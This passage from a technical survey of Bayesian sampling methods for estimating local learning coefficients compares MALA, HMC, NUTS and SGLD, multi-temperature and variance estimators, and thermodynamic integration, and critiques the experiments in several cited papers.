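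The test also corrects for flaws in the proposal. A sampler whose preconditioner depends on position could omit the drift correction Γ and still sample the right distribution, as long as q uses the same preconditioner. RMSProp's running average depends on the chain's history as well as its position, so one would have to freeze it first.

Furman and Lau use the acceptance probability only as a diagnostic for SGLD. They compute it on a fraction of the steps, accept every step, and recommend a step size that gives an average acceptance probability of 0.9 to 0.95. Their printed ratio inverts the target densities, and their tuning advice is also reversed, since a low acceptance probability calls for a smaller step. Their q is the density of a proposal with twice SGLD's drift and noise variance at the same nominal step size. On a quadratic direction this doubles log r, so the test is stricter than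 intended. Even in its correct form, the diagnostic detects only steps that are too large, because the acceptance probability approaches one as η shrinks, whether or not the chain has moved far.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the No-U-Turn Sampler

MALA still moves by a random walk. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes longer moves by giving the parameters a momentum p and following the motion for many steps before testing the result. Each iteration draws a fresh p from a standard normal distribution and then repeats three updates, known together as a leapfrog step, J times:

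p ← p − (δ/2)∇U(w)

w ← w + δp

p ← p − (δ/2)∇U(w)

HMC accepts the endpoint with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)), where H = U(w) + ‖p‖²/2 is the total energy. Exact motion would conserve H, so rejections result only from the error of taking finite steps. The acceptance probability needs no factor q because leapfrog steps preserve volume and retrace their path when the momentum is reversed. With one leapfrog step (J = 1), the new position is w − (δ²/2)∇U(w) + δp, which is the MALA proposal with η = δ².

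The user has to choose J. If J is too small, the motion is again a random walk, and if it is too large, the trajectory doubles back and wastes gradients. Hoffman and Gelman (2011), in *The No-U-Turn Sampler*, removed this choice. Their sampler, NUTS, extends the trajectory forwards or backwards in time at random, doubling its length each time. If w⁻ and w⁺ are the two ends and p⁻ and p⁺ their momenta, it stops when

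(w⁺ − w⁻)·p⁻ < 0 or (w⁺ − w⁻)·p⁺ < 0,

that is, when continuing at either end would start to bring the ends closer together. It then picks the next sample from those visited points that keep detailed balance intact. As *Bayesian Inference with Latent Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2022) describes, the doubling can also stop when the integration error passes a threshold. Such stops are useful warnings, since they tend to occur where the posterior is too narrow for the step.

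Hoffman and Gelman also give a method for adapting δ while the sampler runs. NUTS usually tunes δ towards a target acceptance rate during warm-up and then fixes it, so one step size must work across the whole posterior.

### How the cost grows with dimension

A quadratic direction with scaled curvature h (nβ times the curvature of the loss, as before) is simple enough to work out. For both algorithms, with η = δ² for HMC, the logarithm of the acceptance ratio is

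(ηh²/8)(w² − w'²).

Averaged over the target, this is −(ηh)³/32 for MALA and about −(ηh)²/64 for a long HMC trajectory. With d independent directions, the averages add. A constant acceptance rate therefore requires keeping d(ηh)³ fixed for MALA, so the number of steps needed to explore grows like d^(1/3). For HMC it requires keeping dδ⁴h² fixed, so the number of leapfrog steps in a trajectory of given length grows like d^(1/4). Going from a thousand parameters to a million multiplies the number of steps by 10 for MALA and by 5.6 for HMC.

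These rates are mild, but they also weaken the case for correction in large models. For large d, MALA accepts a fraction 2Φ(−√(d(ηh)³)/8) of its proposals, where Φ is the normal distribution function. An acceptance rate of 90% corresponds to ηh ≈ d^(−1/3). Without the test, that step size would inflate each direction's contribution by about ηh/4, which is 2.5% for a thousand directions and 0.25% for a million. By the time MALA accepts most of its proposals in a large model, the error it removes hardly matters to an LLC estimate. (Minibatch noise is a separate error, and full-data gradients remove it with or without a test.)

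The scaling results assume a product target, in which the parameters are independent of each other. *Asymptotic Analysis of the Random-Walk Metropolis Algorithm on Ridged Densities* (2015) points out that most of the literature makes this assumption, and instead studies targets whose mass lies along a thin ridge. Random-walk Metropolis proposes Gaussian jumps without using gradients, and its best acceptance rate for product targets is 0.234. On some ridges, the best rate tends to zero as the ridge narrows, because large jumps are rarely accepted but the accepted ones move far enough along the ridge to make up for the rejections. Tuning to a standard acceptance rate can therefore be a mistake.

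A singular posterior breaks the assumption more severely, because the curvature in one parameter depends on the value of another and no single h describes a direction.

### Where valleys cross

When K = w1²w2², the zero set is the two axes, which form a cross. With the anchor at the origin, nβ = 10⁴ and γ = 1, the posterior for w1 at a fixed w2 is Gaussian with precision 2nβw2² + γ. The valley along the w2 axis therefore becomes ten times narrower between w2 = 0.1, where the standard deviation is 0.071, and w2 = 1, where it is 0.0071.

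A step of η = 0.02 works near the crossing, since ηh stays below 4 while |w2| is below 0.1. At w2 = 1, the same step multiplies w1 by −199 before adding noise, and the test rejects nearly every proposal. A chain that starts in this narrow part hardly moves. Detailed balance makes entries into this part as rare as exits, so a chain that starts at the crossing rarely reaches it.

The effect on the estimate is large. The exact mean-loss value for this target is 0.41 (below λ = 1/2 because the multiplicity is 2), and about 82% of the probability lies outside the square where |w1| and |w2| are both below 0.1. The acceptance rule guarantees the right answer only in an infinite run. A chain that stayed inside the square would give an estimate of 0.09, and one stuck far out on an arm would give 0.50. Either chain could have a flat loss trace, and the first would also have a healthy acceptance rate.

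A step size small enough for the narrow part of the valley avoids the rejections but slows sampling elsewhere. With η = 0.00005, ηh is 1 at w2 = 1, and MALA needs roughly 1/η = 20,000 steps to move a unit distance along the valley by random walk. HMC, with δ = √η, covers the same distance in about 140 leapfrog steps.

*Manifold lifting* (Au, Graham and Thiery, 2020) describes the same slowdown for posteriors that concentrate around a curved surface as the observation noise σ goes to zero. The step size must shrink in proportion to σ, so the number of steps grows like 1/σ² for MALA and 1/σ for HMC. In LLC estimation, 1/√(nβ) corresponds to σ, so the number of steps grows like nβ for MALA and √(nβ) for HMC. MALA's gradients don't help, because near the surface they are nearly perpendicular to it and carry almost no information about the direction along it.

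Au and colleagues tested two versions of HMC that adapt the step to the local curvature, one using the Fisher information and one a smoothed Hessian, on a two-parameter example with a curved valley. Both still needed steps proportional to σ, because a finite step only approximately follows the valley's curve. They avoided this by adding a noise variable for each observation and running HMC on the surface where parameters and noise together reproduce the data exactly. This kept the acceptance rate constant at a fixed step size as σ shrank.

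The method probably would not carry over to LLC estimation. It uses a matrix with a row and a column for every observation, which is impractical for a large training set. The argument also assumes that the low-loss set is a smooth surface, which is false where parts of the set cross. For example, the set w1w2 = 0 consists of two lines that cross at the origin, where the gradient of the constraint is zero.

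A chain that moves slowly along a valley can still estimate the LLC correctly. If the valley is smooth and has the same degeneracy everywhere, the scaled excess loss has nearly the same distribution at every point, so exploring a short stretch is enough. Slow movement becomes a problem when the degeneracy changes along the valley, because the chain must then visit each part in the right proportion.

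The average acceptance rate is a poor guide to whether it has. Nagata and Mototake (2024), in *Algebraic Geometrical Analysis of Metropolis Algorithm When Parameters Are Non-identifiable*, derive the rate for a simpler sampler that proposes Gaussian changes of standard deviation s to one parameter at a time. For large s and large nβ it is proportional to

(log nβ)^(m_i − m) / (s (nβ)^(λ_i − λ)),

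where λ and m are the learning coefficient and multiplicity, and λ_i and m_i are the same quantities when |w_i| multiplies the prior. For w1²w2² the rate falls as 1/(s log nβ). For w1²w2⁴, proposals to w1 have a rate that doesn't depend on nβ, while the rate for w2 falls as log nβ/(nβ)^(1/4). Simulations at nβ = 10⁸ matched the predicted dependence on s where s was large. In an ordinary quadratic direction the rate would fall as 1/√(nβ), so the crossing seems easy by comparison. But the average is dominated by the arm along which the parameter is free to move. On the other arm, the sampler rejects almost every large change to the same parameter.

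Nagata and Mototake suggest inferring λ and m from the formula by adjusting s to keep the acceptance rate constant as nβ changes. However, the formula contains only the differences λ_i − λ and m_i − m, so finding λ itself would require more information. They also had to use replica exchange, which runs linked chains at several temperatures, to get close to the stationary distribution in two dimensions.

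Comparing the estimate with a known coefficient is a more direct check. Imai (2019), *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, repeats Watanabe's suggestion that the learning coefficient is a good index of how accurately a chain approximates a singular posterior. Its mixture-model experiments used HMC. In the example above, the gap between 0.09 and 1/2 would make the failure obvious.

### MALA against SGLD

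Furman and Lau used MALA as the reference for SGLD on a ReLU network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of twenty units and ten outputs, which has 850 parameters if every layer has biases. They drew the true parameters from a normal distribution, generated labels from the resulting network, and varied the dataset size from 100 to 100,000 examples. Both samplers ran at those parameters with a step size of 0.00001 and β = 1/log n. SGLD used batches of 32 and γ = 1.

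The SGLD and MALA estimates agreed at every dataset size, but SGLD was much faster, and its advantage grew with the dataset. With 100,000 examples, a full-data gradient uses 3,125 times as many examples as a minibatch of 32. Lau and colleagues present the same comparison and add that the labels had no noise. They consider the test unfavourable to SGLD because its estimate used minibatch losses as well as minibatch gradients, whereas MALA's used the full-data loss.

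Neither paper reports chain length, which matters because short chains started at the anchor miss much of the slow directions' contribution. At n = 100, nβ is about 22, and a direction in which the loss has curvature 1 takes 4,600 steps to reach 63% of its final contribution. At n = 100,000, the same direction takes 12 steps, but a direction with curvature 0.001 takes 11,500.

Two short chains can agree even when neither has mixed. Suppose a model has 100 directions of curvature 1 and 100 of curvature 0.01, with n = 1,000 and the other settings as above. Its LLC is 100, and the pull towards the anchor lowers the exact mean-loss value to 79. After 1,000 steps of SGLD, the expected scaled excess loss is only 39, about half the exact value. MALA would also give 39, because at this step size it would reject fewer than one proposal in 10,000 and so behave like SGLD with full-data gradients.

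The samplers were also more likely to agree because the labels were noiseless, which leaves almost no minibatch noise near the true parameter. With ordinary label noise in a well-specified model, the formula for minibatch error gives an inflation factor of 6.9 for SGLD at n = 100,000 in a direction of curvature 1, while MALA would have no such error. Noisy labels could therefore have exposed a real difference between the samplers that this comparison mostly could not detect.

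However, the experiment's MALA may have used the proposal that Furman and Lau give for their diagnostic, which would make its effective step twice SGLD's. In the example above, MALA would then have reached 48 after 1,000 steps while SGLD reached 39, so close agreement between chains of equal length would be some evidence that both had mixed. It is unclear from the papers which convention the experiment used.

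Mixing can also be checked without a second sampler, by comparing estimates across dataset sizes. The true LLC doesn't depend on n, while the relaxation times fall by a factor of 400 over the range of dataset sizes. If the estimates levelled off as n grew, that would be better evidence of mixing than agreement between two similar chains.

The speed advantage has stronger support. In *On the Computational Cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Majka, Nagapetyan and colleagues (2026) compare minibatch and full-gradient Langevin steps at equal accuracy, both without a Metropolis test, and find that minibatches require less computation over most of the parameter range.

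### NUTS on physics-informed networks

*Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Barajas-Solano, February 2026) used NUTS to estimate LLCs for networks trained to solve a heat equation with the known solution exp(−t) sin(πx). A physics-informed network takes a position and a time as input and returns the approximate value of the solution there. Its loss is the mean squared residual, where the residual is the amount by which the output fails to satisfy the equation. The networks satisfied the initial and boundary conditions exactly by construction.

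Barajas-Solano describes the network as having two hidden layers of 50 units and 20,601 parameters. That architecture would have only 2,751 parameters, while three hidden layers of 100 units would give 20,601. Training used 50,000 iterations of Adam, with batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32 and two learning rates. The LLC estimates used a fixed set of 256 points, so full-data gradients took little compute. Each estimate used two chains, with β = 1/log n and γ = 1.

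The estimate stayed at about 9.5 across all batch sizes, learning rates and random initializations. Barajas-Solano concludes that training always leads to the same very flat region, which is as complex as a regular model with at most a few tens of parameters. He also argues that the physics penalty is better understood as an unlimited supply of indirect data than as a regularizer, because adding points does not turn the flat minima into isolated ones. Two networks with the same estimated LLC and similar losses still made noticeably different predictions at times beyond the training range.

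The settings may explain much of this striking consistency. Turning residuals into a likelihood requires assuming a noise level σ, which Barajas-Solano set to 1. With that choice, an estimate of 9.5 at nβ = 46 implies that the sampled networks had a typical residual of 0.64. The one trained network whose loss he reports had a typical residual of 0.0043, about 150 times smaller. The estimate therefore describes the volume of solutions within a tolerance far above the loss that training reached.

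The pull toward the anchor was also weak. With γ = 1, a weight that the data don't constrain varies with a standard deviation of 1, while standard initialization in layers of 50 to 100 units gives weights of around 0.1. Different anchors are close together compared with a standard deviation of 1, so chains started from them would sample nearly the same distribution.

Changing σ amounts to changing the temperature. At σ = 0.1, which multiplies the effective nβ by 100, the estimates were consistently slightly larger. At σ = 0.01 they were often negative, and Barajas-Solano rejected that setting. He attributes negative values to anchors that aren't true minima. That explanation is reasonable for networks early in training, but it would not be enough for the trained network whose loss he gives. Its entire scaled loss at σ = 0.01 is about 4.3, so a negative estimate would mean that the samples'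 average scaled loss was below 4.3. This is hard to reconcile with a coefficient of 9.5 unless the chains had not mixed. He reports no chain lengths, acceptance rates or convergence statistics that could show whether they had.

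## Estimates from the loss at several temperatures

The mean-loss estimator depends on the anchor's loss even when the sampler is perfect. It multiplies that loss by nβ, so with a million examples and β = 1/log n, an error of 0.001 in the anchor's loss shifts the estimate by 72. Cai measured the effect on small networks trained on MNIST digits, using the same chains and changing only the loss that the estimator subtracts. At epoch 40, the standard choice, the checkpoint's own loss, gave an estimate of 253. The lowest loss along the chain gave 117, and the lowest loss found around the fully trained network gave 503. At epoch 1, the standard choice gave −3,161 because the checkpoint was not yet near a minimum and the chains moved to lower loss.

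The way the average loss changes with temperature also contains λ, and no reference loss is needed to measure it.

### Two temperatures

Write E(β) for the mean of the total loss nL_n under the tempered posterior. The expansion that Watanabe proved for β proportional to 1/log n is

E(β) = nL_n(w0) + λ/β + U_n √(λ/(2β)) + a bounded remainder.

The unknown nL_n(w0) doesn't depend on β, so it cancels from the difference between two temperatures:

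estimate = [E(β1) − E(β2)]/(1/β1 − 1/β2).

For the running example K = w⁴, E(β) is a constant plus 1/(4β), so any two temperatures give an estimate of exactly 1/4. In general the random term doesn't cancel completely and leaves an error of U_n √(λ/2)/(1/√β1 + 1/√β2). For two nearby temperatures, this is half the corresponding error of the mean-loss estimator.

Two temperatures normally require two chains, but Watanabe also gives a version that needs only one. Weighting each draw at β1 by exp(−(β2 − β1)nL_n) turns the sample into one from the posterior at β2, so

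E(β2) = mean of [nL_n exp(−(β2 − β1)nL_n)] / mean of exp(−(β2 − β1)nL_n),

with both means taken at β1. He tested this on reduced-rank regression, which is a linear network with one hidden layer. The network had six inputs, six outputs and a hidden width of 1 to 6, and the data came from a map of rank 3. With 500 examples, β1 = 1/log n and β2 = 1.5β1, he averaged over 100 datasets. The exact global coefficients for the six widths are 5.5, 10, 13.5, 15, 16 and 17, and the average estimates were 5.50, 9.93, 13.44, 14.69, 15.74 and 16.53. The standard deviation rose from 0.19 to 0.88.

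Reweighting becomes impractical as λ grows. Under the Gamma(λ, 1) law for the scaled excess loss, the effective sample size after reweighting is a fraction ((2r − 1)/r²)^λ of the original number of draws, where r = β2/β1. At r = 1.5, this fraction is 52% for λ = 5.5 and 14% for λ = 17, but about one in 130,000 for λ = 100. Reducing r to 1.1 raises it to 44% at λ = 100, but the estimator then divides by a much smaller difference in 1/β.

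### Fitting a line or a curve

With more than two temperatures, one can fit a straight line to E(β) against 1/β. The slope estimates λ, and the intercept estimates nL_n(w0), replacing the anchor's loss. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) did this for neural networks, using five inverse temperatures centred on 1/log(20,000), or about 0.1. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021), which relates λ to Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program for a task), uses the same regression. The justification for fitting a straight line is that the random term and the remainder often vary negligibly with 1/β. The standard deviation of the total loss is √λ/β, so the points with the smallest β are the noisiest, and an unweighted fit gives them too much influence.

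Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026) note in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* that for finite n the mean loss need not be linear in 1/β, especially in deep models, which makes the estimate sensitive to the choice of temperatures. They fit a local quadratic in 1/β instead of a line. They study low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes a large network by learning a low-rank change to its weight matrices, and their experiments cover multilayer perceptrons and transformers.

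The pull towards the anchor, of strength γ, is one reason the plot of mean loss against 1/β is curved. In a quadratic direction, with h equal to nβ times the curvature of the loss, the mean excess total loss is (1/(2β)) h/(h + γ). Since h falls as 1/β rises, the plot flattens, and its slope is (1/2)(h/(h + γ))². At h = γ, the mean-loss estimator gives 0.25 for this direction and the slope gives 0.125, but the correct value is 0.5. The slope estimator therefore avoids using the loss at the anchor but is more sensitive to the anchor's pull.

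Cullen and colleagues use several temperatures to reduce the bias due to the multiplicity m. They still use the anchor's loss, computing the ordinary mean-loss estimate at each β and regressing the estimates on 1/log(nβ). Each estimate is approximately λ − (m − 1)/log(nβ), so the intercept estimates λ with most of that bias removed. For K = u²v² with the anchor at the crossing and γ = 1, Cai's formula gives mean-loss values of 0.390 at nβ = 10³ and 0.427 at nβ = 10⁵. Extrapolating from these two gives 0.482, much closer to λ = 0.5, whereas the slope of the total loss against 1/β is still 0.390. However, the extrapolation has 8.5 times the variance of a single estimate, and an error in the anchor's loss would distort it, because the resulting error in each estimate is proportional to nβ.

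### The limit of two nearby temperatures

As β2 approaches β1, the two-temperature formula becomes −β² dE/dβ. Differentiating the average of nL_n under a density proportional to exp(−βnL_n) gives exactly minus its variance, for any n. The limit is therefore

estimate = β² × variance of nL_n,

the variance estimator that Imai proposed in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*. It needs one chain and no second temperature.

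Imai's proof that the estimator converges to λ has a gap. He differentiates Watanabe's expansion term by term, but Watanabe's theorem only bounds the remainder, and a bounded quantity can have a large derivative. For example, sin((log n)³β) never exceeds 1, yet at β = 1/log n, β² times its derivative can be as large as log n. Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, give a similar proof with the same gap. They let the two temperatures approach each other, but their error bound holds only when the ratio of the temperatures is fixed.

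The result is still correct, because Watanabe's proof method extends to the variance. He expresses the mean excess total loss as a ratio of two integrals and evaluates both after substituting t = nβK. The same substitution shows that the mean square of β times the excess total loss tends to Γ(λ + 2)/Γ(λ) = λ(λ + 1). Subtracting the squared mean, λ², leaves a variance of λ. The relative errors are of order √β and 1/log(nβ), and both tend to zero as n grows.

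### How many draws each estimator needs

Under the Gamma law, the variance estimator needs 2λ + 6 times as many independent draws as the mean-loss estimator for the same precision. At λ = 100, a standard error of 1% requires 20,600 draws with the variance estimator and 100 with the mean-loss estimator.

For two independent chains of N draws each, the two-temperature estimator has variance

(λ/N)(r² + 1)/(r − 1)², with r = β2/β1.

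The multiplier is 221 at r = 1.1, 5 at r = 2 and 2.5 at r = 3, and it doesn't depend on λ. At λ = 100, two chains with r = 2 would need only 500 draws each for 1% precision. For large models, estimates from well-separated temperatures therefore need far fewer draws than the variance estimate, provided that E(β) is close to linear in 1/β over the interval. If it isn't, a wide gap reduces noise but introduces bias.

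### Imai's experiments

Imai compared the estimators on a mixture of two normal distributions with unit variance, fitted to data from a single standard normal. The exact coefficient is 0.75. He ran 1,000 simulations at each of five sample sizes from 50 to 1,000, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and β1 = 1/log n. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in brackets, for the smallest and largest sample sizes.

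| Estimator | β2/β1 | n = 50 | n = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance | – | 0.835 (0.138) | 0.764 (0.139) |
| Two chains | 1.1 | 0.841 (1.023) | 0.798 (0.887) |
| Two chains | 2 | 0.863 (0.154) | 0.777 (0.137) |
| Two chains | 11 | 0.877 (0.109) | 0.778 (0.088) |
| One chain, reweighted | 1.1 | 1.544 (0.951) | 1.430 (0.833) |
| One chain, reweighted | 2 | 1.148 (0.151) | 1.026 (0.131) |
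| One chain, reweighted | 11 | 0.927 (0.117) | 0.821 (0.098) |

The variance estimator had the smallest bias. The noise formula predicts that increasing β2/β1 from 1.1 to 2 reduces the standard deviation of the two-chain estimates by a factor of 6.6, and at n = 1,000 the actual factor was 6.5. The variance estimator has little disadvantage in noise when λ is this small, so the comparison doesn't show how it would perform on a network with λ in the hundreds.

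Imai suggests that the poor reweighted results come from the approximation in reweighting. But reweighting is exact apart from sampling error, and at β2 = 1.1β1 the weights barely vary, so the reweighted estimate should be close to the variance estimate from the same draws. The reweighted estimate averaged 1.430, while the variance estimate averaged 0.764.

A coding error is more likely. If the code reweighted draws from the chain at β2 instead of the chain at β1, it would produce the mean loss at β1 + 2(β2 − β1). That would multiply the estimates by 1.83, 1.33 and 1.05 for the three gaps. Multiplying the two-chain averages at n = 50 by these factors gives 1.54, 1.15 and 0.92, almost exactly the reweighted results in the table. The error would also explain why the reweighted estimates are about as noisy as the two-chain ones. So the table is weak evidence against the one-chain method, which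 worked well in Watanabe's test.

The choice of β = 1/log n also matters for the variance. At β = 1, the variance of the total loss tends to λ plus a generally nonzero term. On the same mixture with n = 1,000, the variance at β = 1 averaged 0.786 with a standard deviation of 0.272, twice the standard deviation of the variance estimator at β = 1/log n.

Imai also tested the variance estimator on reduced-rank regression, averaging over 100 simulated datasets. He gives the sample size as 10,000 in the text and 2,000 in his table's caption. Each cell below shows the exact coefficient followed by the estimate.

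| True rank | Model rank 1 | Model rank 2 | Model rank 3 | Model rank 4 | Model rank 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.5 / 5.50 | 8 / 7.91 | 10 / 9.92 | 12 / 11.75 | 13.5 / 13.32 |
| 2 | | 10 / 10.01 | 12 / 11.75 | 13.5 / 13.30 | 15 / 14.65 |
| 3 | | | 13.5 / 13.49 | 15 / 14.79 | 16 / 15.81 |
| 4 | | | | 16 / 16.02 | 17 / 16.79 |
| 5 | | | | | 17.5 / 17.35 |

When the model has exactly the right rank, the estimates are within 0.02 of the true value, except at rank 5. When it has surplus rank, which is the singular case, they are always too low, by 0.08 to 0.35. A multiplicity of 2 would lower the estimate by about 0.16 with 10,000 examples and 0.21 with 2,000. Multiplicity can't be the only cause, because the rank-5 model of rank-3 data has multiplicity 1 and its estimate is still 0.19 too low.

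Imai wanted coefficients for a model-selection criterion and could simulate data from a known distribution, so he could average over many datasets. In the mixture experiment, averaging over 100 datasets reduced the standard deviation from 0.139 to 0.013. A trained network usually has only one training set, and running more chains on it reduces the sampling noise but not the error due to that particular dataset.

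### Replacing the anchor with averaged predictions

Takio and Suzuki's estimator keeps the low noise of the mean but uses a different reference loss. For each training example, average the predicted probability over draws from the ordinary posterior at β = 1, then take minus the logarithm. The average of these values over the examples is the empirical loss T_n, and the estimate is

[E(1/log n) − nT_n]/log n.

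It converges to λ because nT_n differs from nL_n(w0) by a bounded amount, which becomes negligible when divided by log n. This difference is also likely to be smaller than with a trained anchor. Watanabe's 2024 review gives its expected value as λ − 2ν, where ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the log-probabilities of individual examples vary over the posterior. In a regular model that can represent the true distribution, ν = λ = d/2, so nT_n is on average d/2 below nL_n(w0). E(1/log n) is lower by the same amount because the model has fitted noise in the data, so the two errors cancel. In a singular model, the lowest training loss can be much further below nL_n(w0), so anchoring at a trained parameter risks a larger error.

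Takio and Suzuki tested the estimator by fitting a mixture of two Poisson distributions to 750 draws from a single Poisson distribution. The learning coefficient λ is again 0.75. The last two columns below compare each estimator's variance with that of the empirical-loss estimator. The first of these uses the measured variances, and the second uses the variances the Gamma law predicts if the reference loss nT_n has no sampling noise.

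| Estimator | Mean | Variance | Ratio | Predicted ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empirical loss | 0.758 | 0.0043 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 0.754 | 0.0172 | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| Two temperatures, β2 = 1.5β1 | 0.777 | 0.0530 | 12.2 | 13 |
| Two temperatures, β2 = 3β1 | 0.773 | 0.0113 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Two temperatures, β2 = 5β1 | 0.773 | 0.0075 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Two temperatures, β2 = 1,000β1 | 0.808 | 0.0072 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

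The last row tests the standard method. Its β2 is about 151, at which the posterior concentrates on the parameters with the lowest training loss, so the two-temperature formula nearly reduces to the mean-loss estimator anchored at the training minimum. The bias in this row is 0.058, seven times that of the empirical-loss estimator, which suggests that averaging predictions gives a better reference.

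Takio and Suzuki also examined how an abnormal chain affects the variance and empirical-loss estimates. They fitted a four-component normal mixture, with a true coefficient of 1.25, to 1,500 examples. In one run the chain made an abnormal excursion, and the variance estimate was 4.07 while the empirical-loss estimate was 1.59. In the runs just before and after it, both methods gave between 1.19 and 1.31. When they added 50 artificial outliers and made them more extreme, the error grew quadratically for the variance estimate but only linearly for the empirical-loss estimate.

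The method needs a second chain at β = 1, which would be harder to run on a network. The scaled curvature is log n times larger at β = 1 than at β = 1/log n, so with a million examples SGLD would need steps about 14 times smaller to keep the same stability margin.

### Use on neural networks

Most recent work on networks still uses the anchored mean-loss estimator. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* uses it for transformers, and Barajas-Solano also chooses it, though he mentions Watanabe's and Imai's estimators as alternatives. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) applies it to small networks whose target function is zero. The reference loss is correct there because the anchors are global minima by construction, for instance with the output weights set to zero, but the anchor in a trained network isn't guaranteed to be a minimum.

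Cai's MNIST experiments are the most detailed use of the variance estimator on networks, and they show a problem that doesn't arise when the loss is computed on the full dataset. A minibatch loss varies from batch to batch even when the parameters are fixed. This noise mostly cancels when the losses are averaged, but it adds to their variance, which the estimator multiplies by (nβ)². In a toy example with K = u², nβ = 10⁴ and noise of 0.002 in each loss evaluation, the noise added 6.25 to an estimate that should have been about 0.5, even with 64 evaluations averaged per draw.

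Cai corrects for minibatch noise by evaluating each retained draw on several independent minibatches, measuring how much the losses vary at fixed parameters, and subtracting that contribution from the variance. In the toy example, this reduced the estimate from 6.83 to 0.58. On the MNIST networks, minibatch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40. Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected estimate fell from 801 to 559, while the corrected one rose from 180 to 228. Cai doesn't interpret the corrected values as learning coefficients, because they depend on the localization strength and include a contribution from the slope of the loss. The rise also disappeared when he removed the linear part of the loss variation.

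The correction applies only to the measurement of the loss. Errors in the chain's sampling distribution remain, and they affect the estimators differently. In a quadratic direction, a finite step size multiplies the mean-loss contribution by 1/(1 − ηh/4), and Cai's calculation shows that it multiplies the variance contribution by the square of that factor. Minibatch gradients further enlarge the spread of the samples, and the variance estimator squares the factor of this enlargement too.

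A slope estimate can avoid most of this error if the step size changes with temperature. In a well-specified model, gradient noise from batches of size m multiplies a quadratic direction's contribution by 1 + (nβ/m)(ηh/4). Keeping ηβ constant across temperatures also keeps ηh constant, so the noise adds the same amount to the total loss at every β. This shifts the intercept but not the slope. If η is the same at every temperature, the noise lowers the slope.

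With a million examples, β = 1/log n, batches of 500 and ηh = 0.004, a direction that should contribute 0.5 contributes 0.573 to the mean-loss estimate and 0.657 to the variance estimate. The slope between two nearby temperatures is 0.427 when η is held fixed and 0.501 when ηβ is held fixed. The calculation covers only quadratic directions, but it gives a reason to fit a slope even when the anchor is a true minimum.

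## Thermodynamic integration and power posteriors

The slope of the mean loss against 1/β estimates the exponent λ in the volume law but not the constant c. Integrating the mean loss over β gives the free energy, which depends on both.

The constant can matter more than the exponent. Suppose two minima have the same loss and ten quadratic directions each, with curvature 1 in every direction at the first and 100 at the second. Both have λ = 5, but the first has ten billion times as much low-loss volume, so its free energy is lower by 23. Under a flat prior, its posterior probability is also ten billion times as large. Bayesian model comparison needs the constant too, because it ranks models by their evidence Z(1), the probability density that a model and its prior assign to the data. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) likewise say in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network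 at Random* that they are interested in the volume itself, not just its exponent.

### The identity and the algorithm

Let φ be a normalized prior. For a local estimate, φ is a Gaussian centred on the anchor with variance 1/γ in each parameter. Then

Z(β) = ∫ exp(−βnL_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

and Z(0) = 1. Differentiating the logarithm gives

d log Z/dβ = −(1/Z(β)) ∫ nL_n(w) exp(−βnL_n(w)) φ(w) dw = −E(β),

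where E(β) is again the mean total loss under the tempered posterior. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives the thermodynamic identity:

−log Z(1) = ∫ E(β) dβ.

Since −nL_n is the log-likelihood, statisticians usually write this as log Z(1) = ∫ E_β[log-likelihood] dβ.

Friel and Pettitt turned the identity into an algorithm in 2008. They called it the method of power posteriors, because each distribution along the way raises the likelihood to a power β. It has four steps:

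1. Choose a ladder of inverse temperatures 0 = β_0 < β_1 < … < β_N = 1. Friel and Pettitt recommend β_i = (i/N)^5.
2. Run a chain at each rung. Friel, Hurn and Wyse (2012), in *Improving power posterior estimation of statistical evidence*, start at β = 1 and work down, beginning each chain where the previous one ended.
3. Average the total loss at each rung to estimate E(β_i).
4. Add up the trapezia (β_i − β_(i−1))(E(β_(i−1)) + E(β_i))/2.

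The fifth power concentrates the rungs near zero, where E(β) changes fastest. For K = w⁴ with n = 10,000, γ = 1 and zero loss at the anchor, the mean total loss is 30,000 at β = 0 and 0.25 at β = 1. The exact free energy is 2.63. The trapezium rule with ten equal intervals would give about 1,500, almost all from the first interval. The ladder (i/10)^5, whose first nonzero rung is 0.00001, gives 4.31. With 50 rungs, the error falls to about 0.06.

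In this example Z(1) = 0.072, which is an absolute local volume. It is the average of exp(−nw⁴) over the Gaussian, so a parameter contributes fully if its total excess loss is far below 1 and hardly at all if it is far above 1. A sharp cutoff at nK = 1 would instead give 0.080, the Gaussian probability that |w| is below 0.1. Z(1) is smaller by the factor Γ(λ+1) = 0.906, which comes from the Laplace transform. The free energy is 2.63, of which λ log n contributes 2.30 and the constant nearly all the rest.

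However, the absolute free energy depends on γ. Halving γ spreads the prior over more space and raises the free energy by about 0.35 for every parameter that the data constrain, so free energies are comparable only at the same γ.

### Discretization error and sampling error

Replacing the integral with a sum and averaging a finite number of draws both introduce error into the estimate. Longer chains reduce only the sampling error. The trapezium rule usually overestimates the free energy because E(β) is typically convex. For example, E(β) is convex where the power law holds, since it is then a constant plus λ/β.

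Friel and colleagues reduce the discretization error at almost no cost. The slope of E(β) is minus the variance of the total loss, which the existing draws already provide. Writing V_i for that variance at rung i, they subtract

(β_i − β_(i−1))² (V_(i−1) − V_i)/12

from each trapezium. They also choose the rungs adaptively. The estimated heights and slopes at two neighbouring rungs define two tangent lines, and the next rung goes where these lines cross. Both changes together lengthened the computation by about 1%.

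Their test with a known log evidence was a regression for the strength of 42 pieces of radiata pine. With ten rungs on the fifth-power ladder, the correction reduced the bias in the estimate from −0.66 to 0.10, and adaptive rungs reduced it further to 0.04. But the correction assumes that the slope changes smoothly between rungs. In the w⁴ example, applying it to the ten-rung ladder gives a free energy of −1.2, which is impossible because the loss is never negative.

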